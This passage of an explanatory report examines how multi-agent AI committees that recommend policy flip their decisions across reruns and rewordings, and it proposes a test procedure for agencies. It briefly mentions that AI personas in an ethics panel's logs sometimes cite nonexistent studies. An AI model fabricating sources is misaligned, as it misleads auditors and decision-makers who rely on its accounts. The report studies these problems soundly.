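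The differences in accuracy were clearer, with consensus rules doing better on tests of knowledge and voting rules on tests of reasoning. The best rule may also depend on the model. In the legal reasoning tests of *L-MAD* (2026), consensus generally worked better for models with 30 billion parameters or more, and voting for models with about 8 billion. The smaller models often accepted the first or most common line of reasoning even when it was wrong. The exact-replay experiments used a model with about 8 billion parameters, so a remedy that works on it may not suit a larger one.

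Strict rules can also prevent a decision. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), simulated jurors had to reach a unanimous verdict, and the most common outcome was a hung jury. The flip rate should count "no decision" as a separate outcome. If the county discarded deadlocked runs, it would measure stability only on the runs that reached a decision.

A rule that makes members agree more may also make them engage with one another less. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) compared several formats for discussing economic events. Members referred to one another most often in one format and reached consensus most often in another.

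### Leaving out the discussion

The most drastic remedy is to have the members vote without discussion. Shimao and colleagues tried this with the committees they could replay exactly. Decision fragility was often lower when the members judged each reworded scenario independently than after 20 rounds of discussion, especially in fragile scenarios on health, income support and climate. This didn't hold in every scenario, and some fragility remained.

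How much a committee loses by skipping discussion depends on how it combines its members' answers. The committees in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) looked for faulty steps in chains of reasoning. A majority vote scored 9 to 26 points lower than discussion because members seldom flagged exactly the same step. But listing every fault that any member found did nearly as well as discussion, scoring lower in four of six committees and higher in the other two. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from collecting independent judgements. Discussion removed duplicates and contradictions, and produced a single verdict with evidence. A policy recommendation needs this too, since a county can't adopt every measure that some member proposed.

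Discussion can also correct a committee's wrong first majority. Pitre and colleagues rated debates on factual questions by how much members responded to one another, shared influence and changed their views for good reasons. When the first majority was wrong, and an immediate majority vote would therefore have failed, debates with high ratings reached the right answer in 74% of cases and those with low ratings in 40%.

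Kaesberg and colleagues tested two compromises that limit discussion without removing it. Having every member draft an answer before reading anyone else's raised accuracy by up to 3.3%. Having members improve their answers over several rounds while communicating less raised it by up to 7.4%. Both methods preserve some independence between members, so they might also make a committee more consistent. However, Kaesberg and colleagues designed them to produce more varied answers and did not test whether each decision stayed the same when the committee ran again.

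## What unstable committees mean for policy recommendations

No known design change keeps a committee stable on every question, so an agency that uses a committee needs to know how much harm the remaining instability can do. That depends on what the agency does with the committee's recommendations.

### What agencies use a recommendation for

Suppose the county council buys out the 30 lowest-lying homes because its committee recommended it. The council is treating the recommendation as evidence that the buyout is better than the levee. Suppose also that the committee recommends one option in 55% of runs and the other in 45%, and the council doesn't know which it recommends more often. A single run in favour of the buyout then raises the probability that the buyout is the more frequent recommendation from 50% to only 55%. If the split were 95 to 5, one run would raise it to 95%. The council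 can't tell from one run what the split is.

Auditors can also use the transcript as a record. In the logs of ADEPT, the AI ethics panel in the Uehiro Oxford Institute post, reviewers can catch errors such as personas occasionally citing studies that don't exist. But a transcript covers only one run, so Shimao and colleagues argue that an audit also has to test slightly different inputs.

Governments are also supposed to treat like cases alike. Suppose a state runs the same committee for many counties with nearly identical flood problems. If the committee randomly recommends one option in 55% of runs and another in 45%, two such counties will get different advice about half the time. If the recommendation depends on wording, it will vary with the writing habits of whoever prepares each county's file, and a county that can afford a consultant may learn which wording produces the answer it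 wants.

### Evidence from policy tasks

By 2024, the US military was testing language models as planning aids. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic to advise the US president in a fictional confrontation with China over Taiwan. Earlier tests had given models a list of actions to choose from, but these five wrote their advice freely.

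Each simulation put the same prompt to a model 20 times at temperature 1. The researchers compared the answers with BERTScore, a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning:

inconsistency = average of (1 − BERTScore) over all 190 pairs of answers

Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To calibrate the scale, Shrivastava and colleagues altered other texts in known ways. The average score was 0.08 when they replaced words with synonyms, 0.17 when they rearranged sentences, and 0.37 when they changed the meaning but kept the wording similar. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning.

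All five models gave answers that differed in meaning. In one pair from GPT-4, with a score of 0.73, one answer advised withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The other advised spending $200 million on automated defences for the fleet and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats. But both also proposed talks through the United Nations, and a president could follow most of both sets of recommendations at once. The score doesn't distinguish conflicting advice from advice that is only different, so it doesn't measure how often a model reverses its advice.

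The answers were more alike when the prompt asked how to respond to a specific incident, in which a US ship had misfired and caused casualties. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest this was because there were fewer reasonable responses. If so, a county may get more consistent advice by asking a narrower question.

They also tested 20 wordings of the prompt on the four OpenAI models at temperature 0. For three of the models, answers varied across wordings about as much as they did across reruns of one prompt at temperature 0.2, and for GPT-4 they varied less. The paper's summary goes further, stating that equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than temperature does. The larger effects came from prompts that also changed the crisis, the countries or the adviser's role, which may warrant different advice.

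The study used single models released in 2023 and 2024, with no vote or discussion, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It still shows that instability can affect the content of high-stakes advice as well as choices from a fixed list.

*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) introduces PubRec-Bench, a newer benchmark that covers more ordinary government work. It is built from 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and adoption, and serious incidents involving children. A model reads the evidence from a report and writes a recommendation. Experts with experience of government policymaking rated a sample of GPT-4o's recommendations from 1 to 3. When the prompt contained no example, the recommendations averaged about 2.8 for relevance to the evidence, and the experts considered about 60% of them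 practical enough to implement.

PubRec-Bench doesn't test stability. None of its five rating criteria concerns whether a second run would produce the same recommendation. Edwards and colleagues compared two prompts, and the one written by subject experts scored higher. But they compared average quality, and the prompts asked for different things, so the result doesn't show the effect of changes that preserve a prompt's meaning.

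The ratings suggest why stability needs its own test. The recommendations scored about 2.5 for agreement with the human-written ones, lower than they scored for relevance to the evidence, so a recommendation can fit the evidence without matching the human-written one. One run might recommend annual reviews for care-home residents, and the next might recommend more staff training. Both could get the top score for relevance, but an agency that could afford only one would have received conflicting advice.

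### The reliance certificate

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a test for recommendations that nobody can check against a correct answer. The test measures a recommendation's "warrant", which is how far the recommendation holds as the question varies. It covers choices between two options and has four tiers. In the table, the original question is whether a buyout or a levee is better for the county.

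| Tier | What changes | Flood example | Number of queries | Category if the answer first reverses here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The same question again | 10 | No Warrant |
| 1 | Only the presentation | "Levee or buyout?", or "Which is worse?" | About 4 | No Warrant |
| 2 | The question becomes narrower | The same county, if most of the homes are rented | 8 | Conditional Warrant |
| 3 | The question becomes broader or moves to a related case | River towns in general | 8 | Basic Warrant |

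A recommendation that never reverses receives Strong Warrant. Good results in a later tier can't make up for a reversal in an earlier one. The category also helps determine what to check next. Under Conditional Warrant, the county would need to find out whether the homes are rented before it acts, while Basic Warrant would be a reason for a neighbouring county not to copy the decision.

Vardi and Sedoc tested the certificate on 100 everyday and professional questions with seven models. The number of answers with No Warrant ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6-sol to 81 for Llama 3.1-8B. They also put each question to about 21 people. If a recommendation holds under many interpretations of a question, people who interpret it differently should still tend to agree. For six of the seven models, stronger warrant went with greater human agreement, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. For Llama 3.1-8B,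 the correlation was 0.15 and could have been due to chance.

Another 40 questions came in ten sets of four, with one question per category. Experts wrote or reviewed the sets before testing. For all six models tested, the average warrant rose or stayed level from each expert category to the next, and the upward trend was statistically significant for five. The models matched the expert category exactly on only 30% to 60% of the questions, compared with 25% expected from random assignment.

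Asking a model how confident it is doesn't replace rerunning the question and varying its presentation. One question was whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.3-70B both reported 100% confidence, yet both reversed their answers on identical reruns and when the presentation changed.

The evidence for the certificate has limits. Human agreement doesn't prove that a recommendation is right, and Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a model that never changes its answers could receive Strong Warrant for everything. Some changes meant to affect only a question's presentation may also change the question itself. When 18 people compared a sample of altered questions with the originals, they did not judge the two equally broad in about a fifth of their tier 1 ratings.

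### Applying the certificate to a committee

Vardi and Sedoc tested only single models. For a committee, each query would require a whole discussion. The certificate needs about 31 queries, including the first answer, so a five-member committee that holds 20 rounds per discussion would write about 3,100 messages.

The agency would also need to change the pass-or-fail rule. In tiers 1 to 3, Vardi and Sedoc put each altered question to the model once, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. If a committee's answers vary between identical runs, one reversal would be weak evidence that the alteration caused it. For example, if a committee gives a stray answer in 5% of runs, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the eight queries in tier 2 will reverse even if the alterations have no effect. The agency would have to run each version of the question repeatedly and compare its reversal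 rate with the rate in tier 0.

Proportions would also give the agency more information than a category. The immigration committee with roles reached its most common decision in 55% of runs at temperature 0. It would almost certainly fail tier 0, because the chance of ten matching reruns is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.3%. But a committee that reaches the same decision 95% of the time would also fail 40% of tests, and would then receive the same category, No Warrant.

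Policy questions often have more than two options. Vardi and Sedoc suggest that some of these questions could be split into a series of pairwise comparisons. The flood committee would need three comparisons, and the results might be circular, with the buyout beating the levee, the levee beating the wetland, and the wetland beating the buyout. An agency could instead keep all three options in one question and vary their order.

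A committee also has details that shouldn't matter, such as its members' names and speaking order, and Tier 1 should include these. The agency could also record how close each vote was.

### Do flips between close options matter?

Critics could object that the evidence makes committees look worse than they are. The policy benchmark's designers meant the three options in each scenario to be about equally desirable, and a flip between such options may cost very little:

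average loss = chance of choosing the worse option × difference in value

If the buyout would prevent $6.0 million of damage and the levee $5.9 million, a committee that picks the levee 45% of the time loses $45,000 on average, less than 1% of the benefit. Staff time spent eliminating the reversals could easily cost more. Vardi and Sedoc also argue that reversals between close options aren't necessarily defects, because they can show that the model has no strong reason to prefer either option.

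Human judgement varies too. On the median question in Vardi and Sedoc's survey, about 83% of people chose one option and 17% the other, so two people picked at random would disagree more than a quarter of the time. The decisions of human committees also depend on who attends, and nobody can rerun a meeting to measure how much. It would be unfair to reject an AI committee for failing a stability test when no human panel has ever taken one.

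This is a good argument against counting every flip as an error. But an agency sees only that its committee's recommendation flips, not how much the options are worth. The recommendation may be flipping because the committee can't assess the options. If the levee would prevent only $3 million of damage, the same 45% rate would cost $1.35 million on average. Shimao and colleagues leave the link between instability and harm to future work, so their results don't show how much harm the flips in their scenarios would cause.

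Options of equal total value can also affect different people. The buyout moves 30 households, while the levee lets them stay but may push water toward someone else, so the choice matters a great deal to those households. If the council truly can't separate the options, it could hold a public lottery with known odds. An unstable committee in effect holds a lottery too, but its odds are secret and may depend on the layout of a file.

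Secrecy also lets an official who wants the levee rerun the committee and keep only a run that recommends it. If the levee wins 45% of runs, the official has a 95% chance of getting at least one run that recommends it within five attempts. If it wins only 10%, the chance is still 88% within 20 attempts. A human panel is much harder to exploit this way, because its members would notice being asked to decide the same question 20 times.

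Exact replay doesn't prevent this. The official could try several wordings, keep one that leads to the levee and invite the auditor to reproduce the result. Every token would match, but the auditor would have no sign of the discarded wordings. The county therefore needs to know how often its committee changes its decision, even if most of the changes turn out to do little harm.

### A test procedure for an agency

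The following procedure combines the measures from earlier sections. The flood case and its results are hypothetical.

Before the first run, the county commits in writing to the models and their versions, the members' instructions, the number of rounds, the voting rule and how it will handle failed runs. It also commits to accepting a result only if one option wins at least 90% of the runs and leads under every wording. A colleague who doesn't know which option the clerk prefers writes ten new versions of the file, and two other colleagues check that the meaning is unchanged.

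Next, the clerk runs the original file 20 times. The committee recommends the buyout in 18 runs and the levee in two, a flip rate of 0.10. A county that stopped here would conclude that the committee's recommendation was fairly stable.

The clerk then runs each of the ten new wordings ten times. Seven wordings usually lead to the buyout, and three usually lead to the levee. For comparison, the same five members also vote on each new wording ten times without discussion.

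| Test | Runs | Buyout | Levee | Wetland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file, with discussion | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Seven new wordings, with discussion | 70 | 63 | 7 | 0 |
| Three new wordings, with discussion | 30 | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| All ten new wordings, plain vote | 100 | 94 | 6 | 0 |

In discussions of the new wordings, two runs disagree 25% of the time when they share a wording and 45% of the time when they don't, so changing the wording adds 20 percentage points to the disagreement rate. The plain vote hardly varies, so most of the sensitivity arises during the discussion.

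The plain vote may still be wrong. The clerk reads the transcripts and finds that most of the discussions that end with the levee include the argument that half of the 30 homes are rented and the buyout would compensate the landlords but not the tenants. The three wordings that favour the levee all list the residents near the top of the file. The layout has been affecting whether the members discuss the tenants at all, and the council has to decide how much the tenants' interests should count.

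The clerk also checks that the committee responds to a change that matters. With the budget cut to $2 million, only the wetland is affordable, and the committee recommends it in all ten runs.

The county then reports the whole distribution of outcomes instead of one transcript. In its summary, it might state that 69 of 100 discussions of the new wordings led to the buyout and 31 to the levee, that three of the ten wordings led to the levee more often than the buyout, and that the members chose the buyout in 94 of 100 votes without discussion. The county publishes the wordings, settings and transcripts with the summary, including the transcripts of abandoned runs. The auditor can check that none are missing by comparing the number of runs with the AI company's bill.

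The result fails both parts of the county's standard, so people have to make the decision. The council receives both the buyout and the levee as open options, as it would from a rule that returns several answers near a tie, with the best arguments for each. If the county wants to try a steadier design, such as a committee without a Chair, it has to settle on the new set-up and then repeat the whole test. Trying designs until one recommends the preferred option would be another form of selective rerunning.

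Other agencies might reasonably set the 90% standard higher or lower. Demolishing 30 homes is permanent, and Vardi and Sedoc point out that evidence good enough for a cheap, reversible decision may be too weak for a costly or permanent one.

The full test takes 130 discussions, or about 13,000 messages, which is too many for a minor decision. An agency could instead run one discussion for each of 20 wordings and continue the test only if the recommendations differ.

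### Legal and official requirements

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring stability by law. Article 15, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. The natural reading is that these levels must stay steady, not each individual answer. A committee that is right 80% of the time every month might comply even if many of its decisions change from run to run.

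Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. This wording comes closer to covering repeatability and input sensitivity, but the article doesn't set a maximum flip rate or prescribe a test. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but need not state how often its answers change. The European Commission is responsible for encouraging better benchmarks and measurement methods.

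Two other parts of Article 15 could mislead a buyer of committees. The article allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup systems. A vendor might describe a committee's five members as redundancy, although members that read one another's messages can spread an error as well as correct it. The article also covers feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence a system's later inputs, but only in systems that continue to learn after release. That provision probably wouldn't cover a committee of fixed models that amplifies a stray remark within one discussion.

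The requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. High-risk systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

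The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses in Annex III. A committee that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that compares flood defences doesn't clearly fit any of these four categories. The Act may therefore not require many committees that give general policy advice to be stable.

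American guidance is less specific. NIST, the US standards agency, is revising its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The current version's contents page lists "valid and reliable" first among the qualities of trustworthy AI.

In its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST aims for valid and reproducible results but warns that such benchmarks are less effective for subjective tasks (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*). Choosing between a buyout and a levee is a subjective task. In a companion publication, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). That distinction helps with averages over many questions, but the county has only one question to decide.

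Executive Gov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* lists six kinds of monitoring for systems already in use, including checks on whether a system consistently performs its intended task, and reports that there are no widely accepted standards for monitoring tools. A county that relies on a committee for years would need to repeat its stability test whenever the provider updates a model.

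Government buyers may be able to demand such tests. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a plan by NIST and the General Services Administration (GSA) to write evaluation guidelines and checklists that other agencies can adopt. The GSA, which buys technology for US federal agencies, has also drafted a contract clause that would let the government test a supplier's AI for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". Those factors could include repeatability and sensitivity to wording.
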